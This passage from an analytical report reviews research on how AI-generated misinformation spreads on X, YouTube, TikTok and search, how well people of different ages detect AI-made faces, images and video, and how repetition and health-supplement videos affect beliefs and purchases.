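The fullest comparison of AI-made and other falsehoods, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), uses data from Community Notes, a scheme in which X's users write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note publicly once people with differing views have rated it helpful. The dataset contains all 82,076 posts with a publicly displayed note from January 2023 to January 2025. A language model was used to identify the posts that a note described as AI-made, which numbered 6,024, or 7.33%.

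On average, the AI-made posts drew 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of that gap could come from other differences between the groups. For instance, AI-made posts were more often about entertainment, and only 13% of them had no picture or video, compared with 30% of the others. When the team used a statistical model to compare posts with similar subjects, tone, media, authors and dates, the gap shrank to 12.3% more impressions, 15.9% more reposts and 19.3% more likes.

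The AI-made posts spread further although they seemed less believable. The team's language model rated 77% of them low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. Three trained people compared sample pairs of posts and mostly agreed with the model's ratings. The team did not ask people who had seen the posts on X how believable they found them. Across all the misleading posts, those rated medium or high in believability got fewer likes and impressions than those rated low. People evidently share things for reasons other than believing them, so share counts are a poor guide to belief.

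These results apply only to posts that received a helpful note, which were not typical. They averaged about 2 million impressions, roughly a thousand times the mean for Li and Gao's election tweets. Selection could also explain why the AI-made posts had larger audiences. For example, note writers might correct a false claim about a vaccine straight away, but an obviously fake picture only once it has gone viral. The AI-made posts in the sample would then have larger audiences even if AI-made falsehoods as a whole spread no further than others. The opposite bias is also possible, and the data can't show which is stronger.

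The researchers also did not compare AI-made falsehoods with accurate posts, or look at slop that makes no false claim. The accounts they studied had large followings, averaging about 596,000 for the AI-made posts and 882,000 for the other posts, so the findings may not apply to new channels with few subscribers.

The data stop in January 2025, before Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora app made it easy to produce realistic video with sound. Other platforms also seem to differ from X. Health was the subject of only 4% of the AI-made posts in this study, but of 57% of the AI-made misinformation that fact-checkers found on TikTok in October 2025. The safest conclusion is that, on X up to early 2025, being AI-made did not hold back misleading posts that had already attracted attention, and may have helped them modestly.

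### Accounts that repeatedly mislead

The European fact-checkers at Science Feedback compared whole accounts instead of single posts, measuring engagement as likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers. On YouTube, accounts that had posted at least two false or misleading items got about 11 times as much engagement as credible accounts, though an appendix to the report puts the figure at 8. On X they got about 10 times as much, and on LinkedIn there was no significant difference.

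Account size complicates the comparison, because small accounts usually get more engagement per follower than large ones, and the unreliable accounts were much smaller. On X, they averaged 115,000 followers, while the credible ones averaged about a million. Science Feedback therefore also sorted the accounts into four groups by size and compared them within each group. The last column gives the range of the four results.

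| Platform | Engagement per post per follower, low- versus high-credibility accounts | Views per post per follower | Engagement, accounts of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | about 11 times | about 5 times | about 2 to 7 times |
| X | about 10 times | about 5 times | about 3 to 28 times |
| TikTok | about 2 times | about 2 times | no clear difference, except about 2 times among the largest |

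The advantage remains on YouTube and X, but the YouTube figure is well below 11 for accounts of similar size. The figure of 28 on X comes only from the largest accounts.

Unreliable accounts on X get five times as many views per follower as credible accounts but have a ninth of the followers, which, by a rough calculation from averages, gives them a little over half as many views per post. This fits Li and Gao's data, in which low-credibility tweets had about a third as many impressions as those linking to mainstream news. Unreliable accounts are closing the gap in followers, however. Their followings on X grew by 1.4% a month between spring 2025 and early 2026, compared with 0.4% for credible accounts. On TikTok, credible accounts grew faster.

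These findings are not specific to AI, because Science Feedback chose accounts by what they posted, not how they made it. They also don't prove that the software favours falsehood, since unreliable accounts may attract keener followers, who would react more in any feed. But a system that scores posts by predicted reactions will give accounts with keen followers extra reach, so slop makers have good reason to copy the style of unreliable accounts.

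### Search results and Google Discover

Articles reach most of their readers through search engines. A search engine finds pages that match the words someone has typed, then ranks them using many signals. These include links from other sites, which favour established publishers on any popular subject. This is probably the main reason why people, rather than AI, wrote 86% of the articles that Graphite checked in the top Google results.

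A content farm does better with questions that few pages answer. Someone who searches for a famous spa will find hundreds of established pages about it, but someone who searches for hot springs near Weldborough may well find the invented article near the top, because the springs don't exist and no tourist board has written about them. Volume helps here too. If a site publishes 10,000 articles on obscure questions and each brings in two visitors a day, it gets 20,000 visitors a day without ranking well for any popular search. X's 2025 code dropped posts after 48 hours, but a page in search results can keep misleading people for years.

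Google Discover works more like a social feed than a search engine, because it chooses articles by predicting what will interest each person. Readers at first see only a headline, a picture and the name of the site, so an invented headline competes with a true one on nearly equal terms. Traffic from Discover tends to come in bursts, which suits site operators who can publish on whatever people are reading about that morning.

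The French study that found 23 million people visiting AI-generated news sites gives some idea of the scale, because it covered only sites that had done well in Discover or on Microsoft's news portal. It did not report how many readers came through those services, and some may have arrived through search or links. But most of these sites have no reputation that would lead people to seek them out.

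### Fake engagement

If reactions determine who sees a post, makers have a reason to fake them. They can buy likes, comments and followers from services that run large numbers of automated accounts, and a small purchase should matter most in the trial stage. Suppose 300 people see a new video and 6 of them (2%) like it. If 30 automated accounts also watch it to the end and like it, the rate rises to 36 out of 330, or 11%, which could easily get the video shown to more people.

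The effect soon wears off, though. If the next 10,000 people also like the video at a rate of 2%, the overall rate falls back to about 2.3%, and the software is no more likely to promote it than it was at the start. Bought reactions can get a dull video past the first test, but to reach millions the maker would have to keep buying them or have a video that real viewers react to. Platforms also try to detect fake accounts and discount their reactions, so some purchases achieve nothing.

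The fraud is simpler where each play earns money directly. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. That is the best figure available, but it covers fraud to collect royalties, not to gain reach. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much of the engagement with slop videos is fake, which leaves some doubt about the results above. On YouTube, the accounts that Science Feedback rated unreliable had 11 times the engagement per follower of reliable ones but only 5 times the views per follower, so their viewers reacted about twice as often. This could be because viewers were angry or excited, or because likes were bought.

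Search has its own version in the links that businesses buy on AI-written news sites.

Makers can also get real people to react to videos whose content they don't care about. A caption can ask viewers to type "Amen", or to follow if they support veterans. An obvious mistake may draw comments from people pointing it out. This engagement is almost useless for judging the video, and fraud detectors would not catch it because it comes from real people.

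### Ranking by interest

Platforms usually defend themselves by saying that they show people what interests them, whoever or whatever made it. Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, has said that its algorithm treats slop the same way as content that people make, according to Li and Banks. On this view, someone who likes AI cats will see more of them, and someone who doesn't can stop seeing them by ignoring them. Google has taken a similar position on search since 2023, saying that it rewards good content however people produce it.

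There are decent arguments for not ranking posts by whether they are AI-made or true. A rule against all AI-made content would penalize a teacher's animated diagram along with fake news bulletins. Ranking by truth would be even harder because, as Li and Gao point out, nobody has yet checked a new post's claims when the software must score it. Many people also enjoy AI-made cat videos.

Li and Banks reply that the policy makes each user responsible for cleaning up their own feed. The system treats a like or share as a request for more slop, though the user perhaps didn't realise what the video was, and the tools for refusing it are often weak. The defence also assumes that the signals of interest are authentic. Pauses are unreliable signals because people pause on things they would never choose to see. Even authentic interest, such as that of someone planning a trip to the hot springs, is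 no evidence that the viewer would still be interested after learning that the story was invented.

Platforms do not rank by interest alone. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of accounts that paid for its blue tick by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that those boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code, although the ranking model still receives information on who has a tick. Since X has raised accounts' scores because they paid, it can hardly argue that its ranking should ignore their record of posting falsehoods.

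## Who watches and why they accept it

Many people evidently don't reject the false videos that their feeds show them. Tani writes that viewers of the political channels with hired presenters "either didn't notice or didn't mind". Some people don't notice because they look for signs that something is wrong and miss them. Others never look, because they are scrolling and the question doesn't occur to them.

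Telling whether AI made a video is also a different skill from telling whether its claims are true. William and Omar were real actors, so even a viewer who could always spot AI-generated faces would have found nothing wrong with theirs, but the titles of their videos were still misleading.

### Viewers who cannot tell

Researchers test how well people can spot AI by showing them a mixture of real and AI-made items and asking which is which. The most striking age difference has come from tests with faces. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed 80 faces each to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Half the faces were photographs of real people and half were AI-generated. Participants lay in a brain scanner, saw each face for three seconds, and then had three seconds to rate it from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real).

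Both groups gave the photographs an average of just under 0.2, which is close to having no idea. The younger adults gave the AI faces 0.43 and the older adults gave them 1.28, so AI faces seemed more real than photographs by a quarter of a point to the younger group and by 1.1 points to the older one. Greater trust in general doesn't explain the age gap, because both groups rated the photographs the same. Washburn and colleagues suggest that generators produce average-looking faces, which feel familiar, and that older people rely more on familiarity. The brain scans don't explain the gap either. Activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to signs of untrustworthiness, was lower for AI faces than for photographs, but the drop was not significantly larger in the older group.

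The AI faces came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. The researchers had discarded pictures with obvious flaws and replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. People do much better with some newer portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a public web test in which 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits. Some were photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, two leading generators of mid-2025. The participants were right 85% of the time.

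Age still mattered. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.23 on computers, which comes to about 24 and 9 points over 40 years, although few older people used a computer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, separates people's ability to tell from any habit of answering "real" or "AI". It measures the ability as d′, which is zero for someone who guesses. The average was 2.33 for people in their twenties and 0.87 for people in their sixties, and neither group favoured one answer. For people without such a bias,

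share of correct answers = Φ(d′ ÷ 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the two groups were right roughly 88% and 67% of the time. Older people evidently have more trouble with AI faces from new generators as well as old ones. But AI faces do not always look more real than photographs, since participants in this test recognised the two about equally often.

For pictures without people, the choice of generator matters far more than the viewer's age. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 German-speaking adults to sort 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors into real and AI-generated. Participants recognised 87% of the images made by Kolors as AI-generated, but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev. People aged 18 to 24 sorted 65% of all the pictures correctly, compared with 59% for people aged 55 to 64, a group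 of only ten. Participants also mistook about 41% of the genuine photographs for AI.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Half were real, and half were generated with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Older adults scored lower than younger ones, but did not rate their own ability correspondingly lower.

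In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found a similar average accuracy, 60%, among 87 people, but only 43% for clips that Veo 3 had generated from a written prompt, which is worse than chance. The test included only six of these clips, so the figure could easily be different for another six. The participants also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

The evidence on age is less consistent for video than for faces. Washburn and colleagues cite an overview of studies, which found no consistent relation between age and the ability to detect deepfake videos (AI-made or AI-altered footage of people), though some of the studies included few older people. *Is this real?* (2026) reports that analytical thinking and internet skills helped people tell real videos from deepfakes. Internet skills may partly explain why age matters in some samples and not in others.

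For written news, the age difference reverses. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. Older participants were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false, and were also more inclined to call any headline false. Age had a little over half the effect of analytical thinking (0.38 against 0.66 in the same statistical model). The participants were people who take part in online studies, and 70-year-olds who do that may be more comfortable online than most people their age.

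| Material | Participants | Correct overall | Older compared with younger people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from an older generator (Washburn and colleagues) | 147 | not scored | rated AI faces more real |
| Portraits from 2025 generators (Kim and Kim) | 1,664 | 85% | worse |
| Landscapes, buildings, interiors (Högemann and colleagues) | 104 | 64% | somewhat worse |
| Silent video clips (Xue and colleagues) | 973 | 62.5% | worse |
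| News headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 11,561 | 68% | better |

The reversal makes sense if the tests require different skills. Spotting an AI face requires noticing small visual faults, while judging a headline requires knowledge of politics and the world, which people accumulate over time. Judging a video of an AI newsreader announcing an invented event requires both. An older viewer might well believe the newsreader is real but still doubt the story.

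Health videos are harder to judge because few viewers of any age have the medical knowledge to doubt the claims. Zhang (2026), in *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, surveyed 101 Chinese people aged 60 or over who had already seen at least one AI-made health video. They were fairly confident that they could tell AI presenters from real doctors, averaging about 3.9 out of 5. Zhang then ran an experiment with 18 people, 12 of whom watched videos by popular doctors on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, along with versions in which AI presenters delivered the same speech. Most of the 12 said afterwards that they had struggled to tell which was which.

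Zhang describes this as high confidence and low ability, but did not score how often the participants were right. The experiment shows that their confidence weakened when they saw realistic examples, but not that their ability was low. In Kim and Kim's portrait test, however, people who rated themselves as better at spotting AI did tend to score higher.

### Viewers who do not stop to ask

Participants in all of these tests are asked to judge what they are seeing. Nobody asks them to do that in a feed, so the scores probably overstate how alert people are when they scroll. The question itself can make people suspicious. In one experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some participants watched a video with no synthetic content and were then asked whether it had been altered. More than 10% said it had, and about a third were unsure.

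The best-known research on inattention predates realistic AI video and deals with news headlines. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand and their colleagues found that people judge the accuracy of headlines fairly well when asked, yet say they would share many false ones. Their explanation, the inattention account, is that people care about accuracy but forget to consider it when deciding what to share. A rival explanation is that people know the headline is false and share it anyway, perhaps to provoke others.

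*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes an experiment that can help distinguish whether people share falsehoods through inattention or knowingly. Before the main task, some participants rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. This reminder should make people choosier about what they share if the problem is inattention, but make no difference if they share falsehoods knowingly. Reminders did make people choosier. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's relevant experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group.

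The effect is small. If 30 people in 100 would have shared a false headline, a 10% reduction leaves 27. Either inattention explains only a small part of the sharing, or one reminder at the start of a survey does little to correct it, and the experiments can't show which.

Independent researchers had more trouble finding the effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of the original experiments with 701 people and found no significant effect. After they added another 882 people, the combined data showed a small effect, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017. This is weak support because testing the data twice increases the chance of a false positive.

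The wording of survey questions may also create some of the gap between what people judge to be accurate and what they say they would share. Researchers typically ask whether a claim is accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but ask only whether people would consider sharing a story. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that people's sharing answers separated true from false claims better when the sharing question also asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. Some of what looked like inattention was therefore probably caused by the difference in wording.

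None of this research measured what happens when somebody watches a video and scrolls on without sharing it. The closest evidence comes from *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 27 British teenagers aged 14 to 19 about screenshots of their own TikTok and Instagram recommendations. Several said they struggled to tell AI images from real ones when scrolling quickly. A 16-year-old girl said it sometimes took a minute to realise that something wasn't real, and that anyone not paying attention could easily think "oh my god, that's a fact" and move on.

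She was describing a risk rather than a mistake she remembered making. People who take an AI clip as fact usually don't realize it, so interviews can't show how often this happens. The sample was also unusual, since the researchers recruited partly through mental health networks and 70% of the participants were female. Many of the teenagers disliked AI content and avoided interacting with it, but it kept appearing in their feeds.

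The gap between judging and sharing is clearest among older people. *A systematic review on fake news research* cites a 2019 study of Facebook users during the 2016 US election campaign, in which people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as people aged 18 to 29, even after the researchers allowed for ideology and education. If older people judge headlines better, as Sultan and colleagues found, poor judgement is an unlikely explanation. They may have paid less attention to accuracy, seen more of these articles, or cared more about the politics than the facts.

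### Viewers who do not mind

Some people enjoy videos they know are AI-generated. OpenAI's Sora app contains only AI videos, so anyone who understood the app knew the footage wasn't real. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that Sora users still praised videos as "brilliantly executed", discussed the events in them as if they had happened, and debated whether objects fell and broke realistically. These users had chosen an AI video app, so they don't represent everyone who sees the same clips on TikTok.

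People can also be indifferent to AI in videos that make factual claims. A participant in Zhang's experiment said of health videos, "I just care if it makes sense, doesn't matter if it's AI or not." That is reasonable for a viewer who can judge the advice, since a real doctor can be wrong and an AI presenter right. It is riskier if "makes sense" only means that the advice fits what the viewer already believes. Zhang's survey respondents mostly agreed that they judge health information quickly from their own knowledge and experience (4.04 out of 5), and agreed somewhat less strongly that they go by the presenter's appearance or the number of likes (3.59).

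Political agreement has a similar effect. In the headline experiments, Sultan and colleagues found that people were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their own side, whether or not it was true. Agreement had no reliable effect on how well they distinguished true headlines from false ones. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes the same pattern with sources. Conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and liberals did the same with liberal sources.

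Bias towards one's own side doesn't seem to be limited to a particular type of person. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 personal characteristics, including open-mindedness and a tendency to believe in conspiracies. This bias explained a good deal of the variation in who accepted false claims, but it had no robust association with any of the 15.

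These experiments measure what people think is true, so they would miss viewers who know a title is exaggerated but watch anyway because they enjoy seeing an opponent humiliated. Such viewers may not be misled, but the platform still counts their views and the maker earns the same money.

### Who watched one network

The Casgains dashboard, which anyone could find through a Google search, included audience figures for Victoria Foster, one of the political channels with hired presenters. According to Tani, 85% of its viewers were American, 80% were male and 80% were over 55, with most over 65. Three other channels in the network, fronted by William, Omar and Julian, had almost exactly the same profile. One Victoria Foster video falsely reported that the investment firm Citadel had told its staff to "Go to Miami or Leave".

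People over 55 make up roughly four in ten American adults, so they were heavily overrepresented among the viewers. But the figures don't show that the network especially appealed to older people, because it isn't clear what ages are typical for viewers of political commentary on YouTube. American cable news also has an elderly audience, and YouTube may have recommended these channels to people who watch a lot of political talk. The four channels' similar age profiles add little evidence, since many of the same people may have watched all four. The ages are also those of account holders, presumably as YouTube records or estimates them.

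The figures also do not show why these people watched. Most of them could not have avoided the videos by spotting AI, because the presenters were human. Older people are relatively good at judging headlines, which makes a general inability to recognise false news a less likely explanation. Political agreement is more likely, since nearly all the titles attacked Democrats, but confirming it would require a survey of the viewers. Riddance AI thinks the comments on the channels came largely from real people. One of its founders, Mason Broxham, told Semafor that otherwise they came from an extremely sophisticated network of fake commenters that Riddance had failed to detect.

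### The argument from demand

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop spreads because people want more content than humans can supply. The shortage they describe is of niche content. Each person would enjoy some things that nobody has made, because too few other people want them to cover the cost. Economists call the balance between the cost of making such products and their benefit to consumers optimum product diversity. AI changes this balance by reducing the cost. When a $1 video can break even at about 500 views, a subject that interests 1,000 people is worth covering.

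Viewers expect less of a 20-second clip that appears unrequested than of a film they had to search for, pay for and set aside two hours to watch, so the clip only has to be slightly better than nothing. Kommers and colleagues also point to uses that no studio could serve, such as making a realistic picture of yourself walking on the moon.

The argument works better for people who make or look for something specific than for the biggest hits. A cat cartoon with 186.5 million views would have repaid a human animator many times over. Low cost may still explain why the cartoon exists, because nobody could have predicted its success.

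People can also want stories about a subject without wanting false ones. Those who dislike Gavin Newsom may well want more stories about his failures than journalists can find, and AI can supply them without limit, but most of these viewers would presumably prefer true ones. The argument explains why invented news has an audience without showing that the audience gets what it wants.

### Children

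Young children are the other main audience, and Kapwing found the largest share of slop on TikTok in hashtags aimed at them. The distinction between not being able to tell, not asking and not minding hardly applies to a three-year-old, who doesn't expect a cartoon to be real or know how people make one. It makes little difference to the child whether an animator or a model drew the cat. It matters more whether the child learns something wrong, for example from a miscounted row of cookies or a scene that treats hurting animals as funny.

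Kapwing counted videos and did not test any children, so its figures can't show what children learn from them. An experiment could do so fairly easily by showing one group of children an accurate counting video and another group an AI-made one with mistakes, then testing both on the same numbers a week later. It would still be hard to work out how many children had watched such videos at home, because a toddler who watches on a grandmother's phone will probably appear in the platform's figures as a woman over 65.

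Older children can at least describe what they see. The teenagers Winstone and colleagues interviewed often said they had been most vulnerable to what they saw online in early adolescence, and one was using social media at nine. They were mainly talking about appearance, self-harm and hostility, not AI. But one 16-year-old boy said that "Italian brainrot", which features AI-generated creatures, can seem harmless but has "really serious themes" underneath. Some of the clips contain anti-Muslim messages in Italian. British children who know no Italian would presumably miss these messages, as would most British parents checking whether a video was suitable.

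By secondary school, a warning can have some effect. In *Good news or bad news?*, high school students were less willing to share misinformation after a prompt told them that positive content was more likely to be false. They also became slightly less willing to share true information, so the prompt may have worked partly by making them less willing to share anything. Like the adult experiments, the study measured what students said they would share rather than what they actually shared.

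### Skilled viewers also fail

People who speak of an "uncritical audience" flatter themselves, because they nearly always mean other people. Before the video test by Xue and colleagues, participants estimated on average that they would rank 63rd out of 100 Americans, with 100 the best, though the true average has to be about 50. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly scored better than others but overestimated themselves by even more.

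Experience didn't help much with still pictures either. The 15 participants in the study by Högemann and colleagues who worked with visual media got 64.4% right, compared with 63.5% for everyone else, and their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. With FLUX.1-dev, the hardest generator, the more confident people were, the less likely they were to be right. Education doesn't seem to protect people from false news. In the headline experiments, it had no reliable effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, and more educated people were slightly more likely to call a headline true.

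Overconfidence may also help fakes spread, because someone who is wrongly certain that a clip is real may be especially willing to share it. Xue and colleagues found that people who were too sure of their judgements said they were more likely to share clips they thought were human-made and less likely to share clips they thought were AI-made. The study can't establish cause, because participants judged each clip and said whether they would share it at the same time.

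Some viewers are still better than others. In the same study, the top quarter of participants got 82% of the clips right and the bottom quarter got 45%, which looks like a wide range of ability. But each person judged only 18 clips, so luck played a large part. If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of being right on each clip, their scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 18) = 0.114,

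or 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points. Taking out the part due to luck leaves about √(13.7² − 11.4²) = 7.6 points for real differences in skill. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of people would be right between 55% and 70% of the time in the long run. Someone at the top of that range would still misjudge three clips in ten, even when looking for AI.

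## What it does to people's beliefs and decisions

Mistaking an AI clip for real footage usually does no harm by itself. For a false claim in a video to hurt a viewer, the viewer has to take the claim in, believe it at least a little, remember it when it matters and act on it. Suppose a video with a false claim gets 1 million views. If 30% of viewers stay long enough to hear the claim, 20% of those believe it, a quarter of the believers remember it when they face a relevant choice, and 1% of those act on it, then

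1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 150

viewers act on it. These percentages are invented, because researchers tend to measure one step at a time and rarely with the same video. But small losses at each step add up quickly, which makes a view count a poor guide to harm.

The last step, from belief to action, probably varies most by subject. A viewer in Ohio who believes that Russia has destroyed the port of Mykolaiv can do almost nothing about it, while one who believes that a capsule repairs the liver can order it within a minute. The case of the Tasmanian hot springs is unusual because the people who acted on the false claim all turned up at the same hotel, where somebody noticed them.

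### Belief after one viewing

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, tested how strongly 212 American adults believed false news with AI-made pictures. They took 20 photorealistic images from a Reddit forum for the image generator Midjourney and wrote a false headline to match each one. Another 20 headlines were true and came with real photographs. Participants rated how realistic each picture looked and how much evidence it gave for its headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10.

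Participants believed the true headlines only slightly more than the false ones, with average ratings of 4.81 and 4.14. Belief rose by 0.36 points for each extra point of realism in the picture, so a false headline whose picture scored 8 for realism got about 1.8 points more than one whose picture scored 3.

Guo and colleagues expect better image generators to make people more gullible. But the experiment can't show how much the pictures added, because nobody saw the false headlines without them. The more realistic pictures may also have shown more ordinary scenes, which make for more believable stories. The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, because the researchers avoided politics and health, where people already have opinions.

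A second group of 150 people rated their belief without rating the pictures first, giving the false headlines 4.41 and the true ones 4.78. Rating the pictures first lowered belief in false headlines by about 0.3 points and did not change belief in true ones. The second group's experience was closer to scrolling a feed, and they hardly distinguished true stories from false ones.

Belief this weak is also easy to change. When the first group read that a headline was false, the average rating fell from 4.14 to 2.13. Part of that drop came from the instructions, which told participants to base their new ratings on the corrections. Still, the picture's realism no longer made a difference once people read the correction.

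Changing how accurate people think an article is may not change much else. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that telling people AI had made something led them to consider it less accurate but had limited broader effects. Persuading people that an article is true may likewise have little effect on their other views, though belief and doubt may not work the same way.

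### What repetition adds

Most people who see a popular false claim see it more than once, and repetition makes a statement seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes their experiment, in which college students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest only once. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed level. The effect did not depend on whether the statements were true.

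The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. A newer explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit with what the person knows. Both explanations could be true.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It measured the effect as g, the difference between truth ratings of repeated and new statements in standard deviations. Across all the studies, g was 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The last column of the table converts g into a share, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. The share would be 50% if repetition had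 no effect.

| Studies included | g | New statements that a typical repeated one outscores |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 | 64% |
| News headlines only | 0.17 | 57% |
| People just read or heard the statements the first time | 0.47 | 68% |
| People judged whether each statement was true the first time | 0.10 | 54% |
| People had a general warning, before the first reading, that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 63% |
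| People had a specific sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | 43% |
| More than a week passed between the first reading and the test | 0.25 | 60% |

The effect persists after a general warning. It was 0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without one, and the difference was not significant. It doesn't reliably persist after a warning about a specific statement. When people learned that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as less true than statements they had never seen. The result seems to depend on the kind of warning. Feedback after the first reading reversed the effect, while a label reading "false" or "disputed" only reduced it to about zero, though the estimate for labels is based on just five results.

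Judging a claim's accuracy on first seeing it nearly removes the effect of repetition on belief, but that protection seems to fade after about two days. Knowing the facts doesn't prevent the effect, and neither does paying people to be accurate. Feeds are close to the worst case because viewers watch passively and nobody marks individual claims as false.

Repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable, so the wilder kinds of slop, such as a shark in trainers, are an exception. But much of the false news described earlier is about ordinary events, such as a supermarket closing its shops or a bank moving to Florida, which viewers seldom know enough to rule out.

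Rewording doesn't seem to weaken the effect either. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that repeated a statement word for word and studies that repeated only its meaning. If five channels run AI-rewritten versions of the same invented story, a viewer who sees all five has presumably been exposed to it five times.

Some recent experiments more closely resemble what people see on social media. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) showed 165 people obscure statements such as "Women get hiccups more often than men" (false). Five minutes later, the participants judged whether 80 statements laid out as Instagram posts were true. They had already seen half of them. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 6.9, raising the probability from about 54% to 89% for a typical participant.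 Showing the number of likes didn't weaken the effect.

This is roughly three times the average effect in the meta-analysis, probably because of the study's design. The researchers tested people within minutes and used neutral trivia that hardly anyone could judge from what they already knew. Nobody has a political or personal reason to reject such statements.

The effect also applies to AI-generated images. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed people genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of a mixture of repeated and new ones. Repeated images seemed more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, the effect was stronger among participants who were generally sceptical about images. The university suggests that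 cautious people may rely more on repetition. They also start with low ratings, which leaves more room for a rise.

### Health: from the video to the order

Mistaken beliefs about health lead to decisions most easily, and health is also the largest subject of AI-made misinformation on TikTok and YouTube. In the European sample that Science Feedback examined, which included both AI-made and other content, the most common misleading health message was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. The second most common was that conventional medicine is unnecessary or harmful. Together, these messages offer patients a remedy and discourage them from seeing a doctor.

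Repetition strengthens belief in health claims, much as it does with trivia. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites studies that found this effect for claims about tobacco and COVID-19, whether the claims were true or false. It also cites evidence that the first few repetitions add the most and that repetitions work better when spread over time than when close together. A feed that shows someone a supplement video every evening for a week is therefore well suited to strengthening belief in the claims it repeats.

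There is much less evidence linking particular videos to particular decisions. Dr. Isabela Navarro, the AI-generated doctor who recommended honey, had 27,800 subscribers and fake diplomas on the wall. But Science Feedback could not trace the video's effect beyond its view count, so nobody knows whether it led anyone to eat more honey.

In late 2025 the charity Full Fact found hundreds of videos that used AI to make real doctors and health influencers appear to say things they had not said, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory. The videos recommended supplements. One of the people impersonated was David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who specialises in children's health. CMS (2026), a law firm, describes how the fakes presented him as a menopause expert and showed him giving advice on "thermometer leg", a symptom that does not exist. One expert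 reported that it took six weeks and several complaints to get the platforms to remove such videos. There is good evidence of false claims made in real people's names and of what the videos were selling, but not of who bought the products.

Harry Chang's liver advert gives the most direct evidence of an effect on decisions, because it earned money only when somebody bought the product. Assuming the supplement cost $30 and the commission was 20%, the $67,420 that Chang claims to have earned would take about 11,200 orders, or roughly nine for every 1,000 views. Chang may have exaggerated, but even a tenth of that number would mean more than a thousand people bought the pill after watching AI-generated people recommend it.

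The evidence ends with the order. Buyers may have believed the speaker on the stage or thought a $30 bottle was worth a try, and some may never have opened it. If the supplement does nothing, a healthy buyer loses $30. The harm is far more serious if someone with liver disease takes it and puts off seeing a doctor. Neither TikTok's sales records nor a seller's accounts would reveal that, and hospital records would show a late diagnosis but probably not the video that led to it.

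### Emergencies and war

A false picture can cause harm in an emergency even if it convinces nobody. After an earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture spread online that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway lines, stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found nothing wrong with it, but BBC News reported that 32 passenger and freight trains ran late and that the picture was probably AI-made.

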